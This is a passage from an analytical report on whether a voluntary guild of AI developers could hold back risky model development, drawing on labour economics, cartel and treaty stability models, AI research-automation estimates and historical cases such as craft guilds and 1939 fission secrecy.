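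Skill, like membership, is unevenly distributed. According to the Brookings commentary, very few people can extend the frontier, though many more can now work with existing models. One practical measure would be to ask research managers whose departures would most delay the next model, then check how many of those people belong to the guild. Companies would be reluctant to share such a list, but a guild with members in several laboratories could probably compile a reasonably accurate one itself.

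The country where developers work matters for the same reason as the company. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* follows top researchers from the countries where they studied to the countries where they work. MacroPolo defines the top tier as roughly the best 20% of the field and identifies it through papers at one highly selective conference. This method is better for comparing countries than for estimating N, because it includes academics who have never trained a large model and misses lab staff who don't publish. BCG found a net inflow of 32,000 foreign AI workers to the United States over three years, about 7% of the national total, so migration alone could change the coverage of a guild that recruited in only one country.

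The public figures for each company are patchy. The 5,300 figure for Anthropic includes all its employees, while Steinhorn's count of about 1,200 for Google DeepMind includes only the London office. Neither figure shows which company has the people who are hardest to replace.

### Scarcity as bargaining power, in 2020 and in 2026

Belfield's paper gives the fullest account of why the size of the talent pool should matter to a guild. He argues that AI workers won concessions partly because they shared a culture and partly because demand for them far exceeded supply. He quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who said in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around" and that individual researchers therefore had a lot of power.

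In one of his cases, 50 signatories pledged in April 2018 to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, fearing that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. Fifty is a tiny share of any estimate of the pool. But a university depends on collaborators and can't easily hire substitutes for them, and KAIST perhaps gave up little by agreeing, whereas a laboratory asked to delay its main product has far more to lose.

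Belfield assessed AI workers' power using five factors from labour economics. Three favoured the workers, because their employers' products needed constant upkeep, the work required rare skills, and supply fell short of demand. A fourth, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers, because few staff had unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. He thought AI workers did fairly well on the fifth, commitment to collective action. He cites a small British survey in which 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

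Belfield expected supply to grow as universities trained more people, and he left open whether demand would grow faster. Anthropic's staff increased more than fivefold in 21 months, so a shortage of talent has clearly not stopped a leading laboratory from hiring very quickly. That doesn't prove that its developers are easier to replace, since rivals were hiring too and pay for the best remained very high. Belfield also worried that a larger community whose members had not spent years at the same small conferences might be less cohesive. At least 82% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, so a guild can't assume that they share the outlook of the people who signed the letters of 2018.

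Companies' dependence on their skilled staff is the factor that has changed most, though Belfield treated it as nearly settled. In 2020, he argued that a company that lost these staff could not carry on with a skeleton crew. He allowed that this might change marginally if laboratories moved from research to more routine work. By 2026, AI systems were doing a good part of the skilled work.

### How much of the research AI now does

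In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Engineers' daily output of code in the third quarter averaged 45 times its 2024 level. Anthropic's own figures measure who wrote the code and how much they produced, but they don't show who decided what to write or whether the extra code made the models better.

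Anthropic also said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work qualified. OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

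None of this measures how much faster research goes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to find out, with access to internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

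A doubling of progress is far less than a 45-fold increase in code or the productivity gains that staff report. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unassisted, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

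METR's estimate has weaknesses too. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders must largely trust METR's judgement. Progress was also measured on tasks that are easy to check, which may make the models look more capable than they are. Sceptics cited in *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, note that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than its models' capabilities. This need not contradict METR's claim, which was about training compute, because running AI assistants also takes compute. But if the speed-up comes from AI that runs on ever more compute, it still strengthens the position of whoever owns the computers.

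For a guild, METR's most useful finding is that Anthropic staff say research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If that is right, a laboratory still needs willing people for some steps, however much of the code AI writes.

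#### Two papers and two rejections

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an AI agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

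The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents proposed much the same directions as the human researchers but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. They finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

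Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and companies have released stronger models since. A repeat of one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the first setup probably didn't cause them. The split between engineering and judgement matters more for the threshold formulas than the scores do, because it suggests that a rival team could do without many of its engineers sooner than it could do without the people who decide what to try and when to give up.

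#### Is the loop strong enough to run on its own?

If AI improved itself without people, no guild of developers could restrain it. In September 2026, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A different model, from Cunningham and colleagues, implies that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. They calculate that each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call the calculation rough and think the effect has been growing.

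*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Naam also saw no sign at the time that AI progress was accelerating. METR's November estimate counts against him on this point, at least for one company whose unreleased models he could not see. His other argument, that each improvement is harder to find than the last, doesn't depend on whether progress was accelerating.

A guild could lose its leverage well before the loop sustains itself, as soon as a few willing people with enough AI can do what used to take a hundred.

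### How far compute can replace researchers

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how easily compute and researchers replace each other, 2.58 and roughly zero, come from the same data. During the years they studied, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee. This suggests that companies replaced people with compute, and it gives the estimate of 2.58. But models were also growing, so the price of one experiment at the scale of the largest models rose faster than wages. If compute is measured by how many of these experiments it can run, companies do not seem to have replaced people at all, which gives the estimate of roughly zero.

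The two results are too far apart to average. With the larger of the two error margins reported for each, the first estimate could plausibly lie between about 1.3 and 3.9, and the second is unlikely to exceed 0.7. The pace formula assumes a value of 1, which falls between the two ranges, so an assessor who uses it is relying on a convenient value that neither result supports.

The compute data may be the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu assumed a fixed ratio of research to training compute of one to three, which they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The elasticity would be unchanged if the assumed ratio were wrong but the true one were constant. If the true ratio changed over the years, both elasticity estimates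 could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu say the second could be badly wrong.

They also stop at 2024 and assume that AI did none of the researchers' own work before 2025. Their results are therefore about whether a laboratory can run more experiments instead of hiring, and can't settle whether it could run more copies of Claude. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI replacing researchers but leaves out the compute that experiments need, so neither work covers both kinds of replacement.

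#### Asking managers, and reading the accounts

As an easier alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The answers give the exponent a directly. If doubling the researchers would give 20% more progress, then 2^a = 1.2, and a is about 0.26.

The other answers check whether the formula fits. It assumes that doubling both inputs doubles progress, so the same manager ought to expect 67% more progress from doubling compute alone, because 1.2 × 1.67 = 2. If the manager expects only 20% more from doubling either input but 100% more from doubling both, each input limits what the other can add. Extra compute would then not make up for missing developers, which would help a guild. The survey would still collect opinions, and Anthropic's polls show how wrong opinions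 can be.

Company accounts give a rougher answer, based on the share of the research budget spent on people. Anthropic had $23.7 billion of stock awards still to expense over an average of about 2.1 years, according to IBTimes UK, or roughly $11 billion a year. Mint reports $900.9 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030, or around $100 billion a year. People would then account for about 10% of the combined total.

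If half of the computing serves customers rather than research, the share rises to 18%. If half of the stock also goes to staff outside research, the share falls back to 10%. These calculations leave out salaries and compare today's staff with computing that Anthropic will partly buy later, so the present share could well be higher. Still, they suggest a value of perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 for a, well below an earlier estimate of one third for researchers' share of the cost of training models.

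### The speed cost and the split of compute

How much the rule slows members down depends on what it requires. Suppose a model takes ten weeks to develop and the rule adds two weeks of testing, during which its developers can do nothing else useful. Members then need twelve weeks for what takes non-members ten, so c, the fraction of speed they lose, is 2/12, or 17%. If half the team can start on the next model during the test, c is lower. A guild could measure c by comparing project schedules before and after a team adopts the rule.

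AI can make the same rule slow members down proportionally more. If it halves development to five weeks but the test still takes two, members need seven weeks instead of five, and c rises to 29%. This would happen with a test that requires observing a model's behaviour over a fixed period, but not with one that AI speeds up as much as development.

The compute ratio, r, is harder to measure where members and non-members share machines. An assessor would do better to assign each company's compute to whichever side controls its decisions and compare the two totals. Small errors in r can change the pace threshold substantially. With a = 0.2 and a 20% loss of speed, the threshold is 75% when compute is equal and 82% when non-members have 10% more. It is 98% when they have twice as much and 16% when they have half as much.

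### What low, middle and high inputs give

The table shows the formulas' results for three sets of inputs, all with equal compute. The values of a come from the budget shares above, N from the staff calculation, and most values of T from Anthropic's early size. The smallest team, 30 people, is a guess at how small a team AI might soon make possible, and the speed penalties are assumptions.

| Input or result | Low | Middle | High |
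|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on talent (a) | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Speed cost (c) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Pace threshold** | 58% | 75% | 97% |
| Capable developers (N) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,500 |
| Team a rival needs (T) | 300 | 100 | 30 |
| **Rival-team threshold** | 70% | 97% | 99.6% |

In the low column, the guild would be hard to build but imaginable. It would need somewhat more than half of the profession to keep pace, and 700 people out of 1,000 to prevent a rival team. In the high column, fewer than 30 people in a pool of 8,500 could stay outside, and no voluntary body could count on so few holdouts. The middle column is not much better if the aim is to prevent the work altogether. It is not necessarily the most likely case, since nobody knows how probable each input is.

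Automation raises both thresholds. In a profession where a is one third and the two-week test reduces the guild's pace by 17%, the pace threshold is 63%. If AI takes over enough work to bring a down to 0.2, the threshold rises to 71%. If AI also halves development time while the test stays at two weeks, it reaches 84%. A guild could therefore go from leading the field to trailing it without losing any members or changing its rule.

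The rival-team threshold rises as AI lets each willing person do more. In a pool of 3,000, the threshold is 96.7% if a rival needs 100 people, 98.3% if it needs 50, and 99.2% if it needs 25. The percentages change little, but the number of developers the guild can leave outside falls by three-quarters.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* offers one way to think about how quickly this might happen. In its model, each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. If μ were 0.5, technology would have to become four times better to halve that share. If the team shrank by the same proportion, T would fall from 100 to 50 over the same period.

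A different kind of automation would help the guild. Suppose that agents can now do the work of 80 engineers on the rival's team of 100, and the other 20 people supply the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' tests lacked. If people with that judgement also make up a fifth of the pool, N falls from 3,000 to 600 and T from 100 to 20. The threshold stays at 96.7%, but the guild now needs about 580 members instead of 2,900. Those members would be the most senior people in the field, and the engineers the guild had already recruited would no longer count towards the total.

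A rival short of such people might try to make up for the shortage by running more agents. But Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that although agents working in parallel get through many problems faster, the gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. He expects to revise this view as evidence comes in. If he is right, T would stop falling before it reached zero, and the last few people a laboratory needed would be very valuable to both the guild and the employer.

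## How pay and hiring respond when only some developers belong

A laboratory that depends on a few people it can't easily replace will compete with the guild for them. It can first try two cheaper options, which are to give work that members refuse to non-members already on its staff and to stop hiring people who look likely to refuse. If that isn't enough, it can pay extra for developers who aren't bound by the safety rule.

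### Reassigning work and screening applicants

A company can easily reassign the work that members refuse as long as it has enough non-members to do it. Suppose a company has 100 developers and the guild's rule forbids members from doing a tenth of the work. Ten non-members can do that tenth, so up to 90 developers can be members without disrupting the company. If the rule covers half the work, the limit is 50. A narrow rule is therefore easy for the company to work around, although it is also easy for members to keep. These limits assume that the non-members have the right skills, which is less likely when there are fewer of them.

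The non-member premium would probably appear as better opportunities before it appeared as higher pay. If members refuse to work on the company's next big model, non-members get that experience instead, along with the promotions that follow.

Employers may also avoid hiring members. For *Management opposition, strikes and union threat* (2025), Nüß sent 13,000 fictitious job applications to German employers. Applicants presented as union members received 15% fewer callbacks on average than other applicants. Discrimination was strongest at large firms and in sectors with many union members. A similar experiment in the United States, *Blacklist or Short List* (2022), found no difference in callbacks for entry-level jobs that didn't need a degree. The researchers suggest that American unions had become too weak for employers to bother screening out supporters.

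Employers might therefore not screen for members while the guild is small, but they would as it grew. Fifteen per cent fewer callbacks would matter little to a researcher who already has several offers, but it could put somebody looking for a first job at a laboratory off joining. A public list of members would make screening easier, because employers need to know who belongs.

### Why the premium rises before it falls

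When a guild is small, employers have no reason to pay much extra for developers who aren't bound by its rule, because nearly all developers are non-members. Employers start to pay more for non-members when they want more of them than they can find.

Suppose the pool is 1,000 developers, and three laboratories each want a team of 100 for work that guild members refuse. A team is worth $1 billion to each laboratory, so none would pay a premium of more than $10 million per person.

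| Coverage | Non-members | Laboratories that can fill a team | Likely premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | All three | Small, because 200 non-members are left over |
| 80% | 200 | Two | Rises towards $10 million, because one laboratory must go without |
| 90% | 100 | One | Close to $10 million, because three laboratories want the same people |
| 91% | 90 | None | Close to zero for this work, because nobody can form a team |

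The premium is highest at the rival-team threshold, which is 90% here, and collapses just above it. In a real market the drop would be more gradual, since a laboratory might start with 90 people and hope to find the rest. Automation raises the threshold, so it would also keep the premium high for longer as membership grows.

The earlier joining threshold depends on the premium for non-members falling steadily as the guild grows. If the premium rises first, the guild can stop growing too early. Suppose membership is worth $1 million to each developer. Developers join while the premium is below that, and the guild grows to about 70% of the profession, which leaves just enough non-members for three teams. Beyond 70%, laboratories start to outbid one another for the remaining non-members, and members gain by leaving. Joining becomes worthwhile again only above 90%. A guild could therefore recruit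 most of the profession quite easily and still never stop the work.

Employers will bid up non-members' pay only if at least two of them want the work that guild members refuse. A single employer could hire non-members for slightly more than they already earn, because no other employer would pay extra for developers who aren't bound by the guild's rule. If a guild persuaded all but one laboratory to accept its rule, it would therefore reduce the premium for non-members, even without recruiting any more developers.

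### What laboratories already pay for a few people

Recent offers show how much laboratories can afford. In mid-2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff packages worth $100 million, and boasted that nobody important had accepted. Kopytoff (2025) reports in *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence* that departures began within days and OpenAI's research chief promised to revise pay. According to 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on a Chinese business site, Meta denied that anybody had received a $100 million signing bonus, while an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the offers were real and called them quite cheap for the value such people create. Sanders and Schneier (2026) note in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* that Meta reportedly offered another researcher $250 million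 over four years.

Most pay is far lower, though still very high. Pave (2026), which sells pay data, puts the median stock grant for a newly hired senior AI research scientist at $4.09 million. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent about £2.3 million per employee in 2025, up 109% in a year, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. That average covers 110 people, including sales and marketing staff who probably earn much less than researchers. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that pay for elite specialists in China has reached 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million.

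A guild can't rely on non-members becoming too expensive to hire, because companies that spend so much on computing can afford even the largest reported offer. A team of 100 people, each paid that offer's $62.5 million a year, would cost $6.25 billion a year. By 宁明亮's count, the four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion combined on data centres and chips in 2026, so the team would cost less than 4% of an average company's share.

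These offers were for rare skill, however, and don't show what a laboratory would pay to be free of a safety rule. 宁明亮 argues that employers pay these sums to avoid losses, such as a failed training run or a rival getting ahead, and that the extra money comes with the position rather than the person. If the bottleneck moves elsewhere or the company runs short of cash, the person's market pay falls. A guild would create another such bottleneck, and the pay for filling it would last only as long as laboratories could keep up their spending.

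High pay also seems to attract people better than it keeps them. In one year Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures that 宁明亮 credits to the data provider People in AI. A laboratory that needed non-members for a long project might have to outbid its rivals for them repeatedly.

Sanders and Schneier think companies are wrong to chase stars. They cite research in which larger teams consistently produced papers with more impact, and they call the engineer who is worth ten others a myth. If they are right, a laboratory gains less than it expects from poaching a few non-members and still needs a full team. But pay depends on what employers believe, so non-members could still command a high premium even if hiring them helped little.

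### Sorting: where members and non-members end up

Members will tend to leave laboratories that keep asking them to do work they refuse to do. Those laboratories will pay more for non-members, so members and non-members will increasingly work at different laboratories.

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, found something similar without a guild. In Swiss labour-market data, industries that people consider immoral paid higher wages, even after the researchers controlled for many differences between workers and jobs. To test whether the immorality itself caused the difference, they set up laboratory labour markets in which participants stated the lowest pay they would accept for a task. One version of the task involved making a dishonest statement and reducing a donation to a socially useful organisation, while another was almost the same but without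 the dishonesty or harm. Pay was higher for the immoral task and stayed higher as participants gained experience. The people who took it tended to be those who had shown less concern about acting immorally.

A second experiment came closer to a guild member's situation. The number of jobs was fixed, so a participant who turned one down just left it for someone else. Those who took the immoral job could give up some money to reduce the harm. Someone who cared only about results should have taken the job and reduced the harm, but morally motivated participants still tended to turn it down. Guild members might likewise leave a reckless lab even when they could do more good by staying.

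Sorting may still leave some people who care about harm in immoral jobs. In the same experiment, people hired for the immoral job reduced harm more often than people hired for a beneficial job increased the benefit. The researchers didn't expect this and can't fully explain it, but they suggest that higher pay may have made people more willing to give some of it up.

Staff turnover could quickly concentrate guild members at more cautious laboratories. Pave reports that 21.8% of non-managerial AI staff left their jobs in the year to August 2026, compared with 16.8% of software engineers at the same companies. Suppose two laboratories each have 500 developers, including 200 guild members, and each year 21.8% of the remaining members at the less cautious laboratory swap places with non-members at the other. After three years, guild members still make up 40% of developers across both laboratories,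 but their share has fallen to 19% (96 members) at the less cautious one, where refusals matter most, and risen to 61% (304 members) at the other. Real developers also move for pay, projects and family, so this is close to the fastest sorting that such turnover allows.

Developers sometimes move in groups. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left the team behind ByteDance's main AI models within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. If guild members left a less cautious laboratory together like this, it could lose most of its internal opposition at once.

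### Entry: how high pay brings in new non-members

High pay also attracts people from outside the profession. If 700 of 1,000 developers belong to the guild and high pay draws in 300 newcomers who don't join, the guild's share of developers falls from 70% to 54%. The number of non-members doubles to 600, so employers can offer less to hire them.

Universities are an obvious source of newcomers. Sanders and Schneier cite a statistical model of research careers in which highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than average ten-year veterans. Students respond to pay as well. Doctoral interns working on core AI projects at large Chinese companies can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Two years earlier, doctoral interns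 earned about 10,000 yuan a month. One student earning 5,000 yuan a day had been promised 3 million yuan a year after graduating and wanted to graduate at once.

Newcomers can't quickly replace the most experienced people, though. A headhunter told 华尔街见闻 that only about 200 people in China could lead the initial training of a large model. People learn to do this by running very large training jobs, and ChinaTechNews quotes another recruiter as saying that only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain the heavy spending required. Both numbers are recruiters' impressions, and recruiters benefit when talent looks scarce. If the numbers are roughly right, a pay premium would attract plenty of engineers within a year or two, but very few people able to lead them.

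One experienced non-member can make up for part of this shortage. Researchers bring knowledge of data mixes, model sizes and failed attempts, which 华尔街见闻 calls recipes. Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal training at Alibaba, moved to ByteDance in 2024 and quickly helped it make a breakthrough that became the basis of its Seedance model. A laboratory that hired a few such people could have them direct newcomers, so the guild should worry more about who the remaining non-members are than about how many newcomers arrive.

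### When a partial guild holds together

Economists who study cartels have a precise test for whether a group of a given size will last. A cartel is a group of sellers who hold back supply to raise the price, and like a guild it has to cope with free riders. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, call a cartel stable if it meets two conditions. No member would gain by leaving, and no outsider would gain by joining. If *k* is the number of members, the conditions are

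outsider's profit with *k* − 1 members ≤ member's profit with *k* members

member's profit with *k* + 1 members ≤ outsider's profit with *k* members

The comparison uses profits after the move because a firm that leaves a cartel lowers the price for everyone, including itself. So a member may lose by leaving even when outsiders earn more than members do.

In the model, all firms are identical, the cartel sets the price, and outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. In one example, the stable cartel always has three members if the industry has at least four firms. If there are ten firms and each would earn a profit of 100 without a cartel, the formulas give each member of a three-firm cartel 102.3 and each outsider 104.7. A member who left would earn 102.0 and an outsider who joined would earn 104.2, both slightly less than before. If all ten belonged, each would earn 133.3, but the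 cartel never reaches that size because each firm does better by staying out while others limit their output.

In this model, a cartel's stability depends on each departure noticeably affecting the price. With a finite number of identical firms, some stable cartel always exists. If there are so many firms that no single departure affects the price, every member gains by leaving and no cartel is stable. A guild of 900 ordinary developers is closer to this second case. A guild that includes most of the 20 people who can lead a training run is closer to the first, because each of them would notice the effect of leaving.

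#### Barrett's result on environmental agreements

Treaties have the same problem, since no court can force a country to sign or stay. Barrett (1994) concluded from two models that such self-enforcing agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarizes his prediction that an agreement can have many members or require a lot of them, but not both.

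A paper published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through one of his examples. Ten identical countries can each pay to reduce pollution, and all ten benefit from every reduction. With no agreement, each is 3,800 better off than if nobody did anything. If three sign an agreement, they cut more pollution, and each receives 4,600 while each outsider receives 6,200. A fourth country would receive 5,600 if it signed, less than it receives as an outsider, so it doesn't sign. If all ten signed, each would receive 20,000, but a country that then left would receive 32,600. The stable agreement, with three members, achieves about 12% of what full cooperation would add compared with no agreement.

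Signatories in this model choose their cuts to suit the group, so they cut less when one of them leaves. That is the only penalty for leaving, and it is small when the group is large. According to the FAO paper, agreements with many signatories hold only where cooperation would add little to what countries do anyway.

Repeated dealings can help, because countries can threaten to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. But the threat may not be believed, because after somebody cheats, the others would be better off resuming cooperation than carrying it out. When Barrett allowed for this, at most 67 countries could sustain full cooperation under one set of inputs. Another set raised the limit to 102 but reduced the gains from cooperating by more than half, as the FAO paper shows.

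Some of Barrett's assumptions fit a voluntary guild well. Members can leave whenever they like, nobody can force them to keep their promises, and outsiders share the benefits of a safer industry.

Other parts of the model fit a guild poorly, and the mismatches don't all affect a guild's chances in the same direction. Two differences make a guild harder to sustain than the agreement in the model. A guild would probably have a fixed rule and wouldn't relax it slightly whenever a member left, so departing members would escape even the small punishment in the model. Outsiders in the example also keep reducing pollution by the same amount whatever signatories do, whereas developers outside a guild can take over the work that members refuse.

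However, developers differ in skill and conviction, and the FAO paper notes that such differences can make it easier to see how an agreement starts. Barrett's model also leaves out conscience. Participants in Schneider and colleagues' second experiment gave up pay to avoid immoral work even though somebody else would do it, which the countries in his model would never do. His figure of three is therefore a poor guide to how large a guild could get. His more useful warning is that members have the most reason to leave when a rule is strong enough to change a laboratory's plans.

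A weaker commitment can sustain a larger group. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) models signatories who cooperate only partly, and finds that the group can be large and grow over time. A guild that began with a modest rule might do the same, but it would have to tighten the rule later without losing the people it had attracted.

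### What partly unionised industries show

Trade unions provide evidence of what happens when only some workers in a market belong. In American manufacturing, union members earned more where unions covered more of their industry. Freeman and Medoff (1978) compared pay across industries with different shares of organised workers in *The Percent Organized Wage (POW) Relationship for Union and for Nonunion Workers*, the working paper behind their 1981 article. They argue that where coverage is higher, unionised firms face fewer non-union competitors and lose less business when they raise wages. Blanchflower and Bryson (2004), in *What Effect Do Unions Have on Wages Now*, report that a 10% increase in organising raised union pay by 1.5% among manual workers. Non-union pay in manufacturing rose little or not at all.

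This supports the idea that an organised group gains strength as employers run out of alternatives. But unions bargain for higher pay, so their members usually earn more, whereas a guild asks its members to turn down work, so non-members may gain instead. The evidence also comes mainly from workers unlike AI developers. Blanchflower and Bryson estimate that union members in the private sector earned 17% more than similar non-members in 1996–2001, but only 3% more among people with at least four years of college.

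Later studies disagree about what non-members gain. Neumark and Wachter (1995), in *Union Effects on Nonunion Wages*, followed the same industries and cities between 1973 and 1989, so permanent differences between them could not distort the results. Non-union workers' relative pay fell when organising increased within an industry but rose when it increased within a city. Employers may raise pay to keep a union out, but higher union wages can also cost some members their jobs and push them to compete for non-union ones. Similarly, guild members who lost their jobs at one laboratory could hold down pay for non-members at another, if they gave up the rule to find work.

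More recent work mostly finds that non-members gain from unions. Denice and Rosenfeld, in *Unions and Nonunion Pay in the United States, 1977-2015*, used survey data on millions of workers and found that unions raised non-union pay substantially. Green, Sand and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Unions on Non-Union Wage Setting*, compared workers in the same industries across American cities. New hires' average real pay fell by 16% between 1980 and 2010, adjusted for changes in the mix of workers. Green and colleagues estimate that the decline of unions explains nearly a third of that fall, or about five percentage points, and that about half of this effect was due to lower pay for non-union workers. They acknowledge that earlier estimates varied greatly with the method used, and their own depend on a detailed model of bargaining.

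They also separate two reasons why non-union workers benefit. Employers may fear that their own staff will unionise, or staff may be able to threaten to leave for a union job elsewhere. The second reason explains nearly all the effect. A guild could benefit in the same way if some laboratories accepted its rule and paid well, because members elsewhere could credibly threaten to move there. Non-members with the same skills could make that threat too, so they would again benefit from a guild they hadn't joined.

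### How membership could raise a developer's value

Guild membership could also make developers more valuable to employers. An insurer might charge less to cover a model that members had built, an auditor might accept members' signatures as evidence of careful work, or a customer might require those signatures. Employers would then compete for members and might pay them more than non-members.

Suppose an insurer charges a laboratory $50 million a year less if all 100 developers on a project belong to the guild. Membership is then worth up to $500,000 a year per developer to the employer. That would easily outweigh the small premium laboratories might pay non-members when few developers belong, but not the $10 million they might pay when non-members are scarce, so the discount would help a guild most at the start. If three laboratories each wanted one team of members, they would need 300 people,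 and the next developer to join would not increase any laboratory's discount. Further growth would require insurers or customers to demand members on more projects.

Some evidence suggests that employers could benefit from accepting a guild's rule. Sanders and Schneier cite studies finding that industrial research jobs that let scientists publish can attract people for about 20% less pay than similar jobs that don't. Schneider and colleagues review research finding that firms with better environmental ratings pay lower wages, and that one firm attracted substantially more applicants when it advertised its work as socially oriented. A laboratory that followed the guild's rule might similarly be able to hire good people for less. That would give it a reason to welcome the guild, but the rule would lower members' salaries. Membership would raise their pay only if an insurer, auditor or customer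 valued it enough to make the laboratory compete for them.

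## How non-members take over work that members refuse

AI developers have rarely tested how easily an employer can replace people who refuse work, but other professions have a long record of members refusing work that others then did. Each case below covers who refused, who took over the work, how soon, and what would have stopped the replacements. These famous cases probably make replacement look more certain than it is, because refusals that quietly ended a project leave little evidence.

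### Craft guilds and village weavers

Craft guilds in medieval and early modern towns limited how many apprentices a master could take, which tools and materials members could use, and often how much they could produce. Members refused to work outside these limits, mostly to protect their prices. Textile merchants avoided the limits by taking wool or flax to villagers outside the town guild's authority, who spun and wove it at home for less money. The shift took generations because merchants had to build networks of suppliers and village households had to learn the trade.

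The guilds tried to stop rural competitors by force. In fourteenth-century Flanders, Ghent and Ypres obtained bans on cloth-making in the surrounding countryside, and townsmen went out to the villages to smash looms, but the rural industry survived. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues in *The European Guilds* (2019) that guilds kept their power where rulers enforced their privileges, usually in return for money or political support. Rural competitors were stopped only where a government was willing to extend the guild's rules to them. In the Black Forest region of Württemberg, the state allowed a guild of worsted weavers to cover villages as well as towns, and that guild lasted for about two centuries.

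Ogilvie also shows that guilds commonly shut out women, Jews and migrants, so many of the people who undercut guilds were those they had excluded. An AI guild that accepted anyone who promised to keep its safety rule would create fewer such rivals. The comparison is also weak because villagers who wove cheap cloth harmed guild members' incomes but probably helped their customers, which cannot be said of a laboratory that trains a model after it fails a safety test.

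### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one first. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists might withhold such results. In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi found the extra neutrons in separate experiments at Columbia University. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to delay publishing them.

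Joliot's group published the same finding in *Nature* on 18 March. When the Americans cabled Paris to propose that both sides withhold their results, Joliot replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work in Washington. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. A week later the Paris group published its estimate that each split nucleus released about 3.5 neutrons, and within days two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German military about a possible new explosive.

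Szilard had persuaded most of the people who mattered to stay silent, but this gained him almost no time. Although only a handful of laboratories could do the experiment, they were within weeks of one another, so one refusal was enough to end the delay. Joliot refused because he doubted that everyone else would stay silent, and the news from Washington gave him good reason to doubt it.

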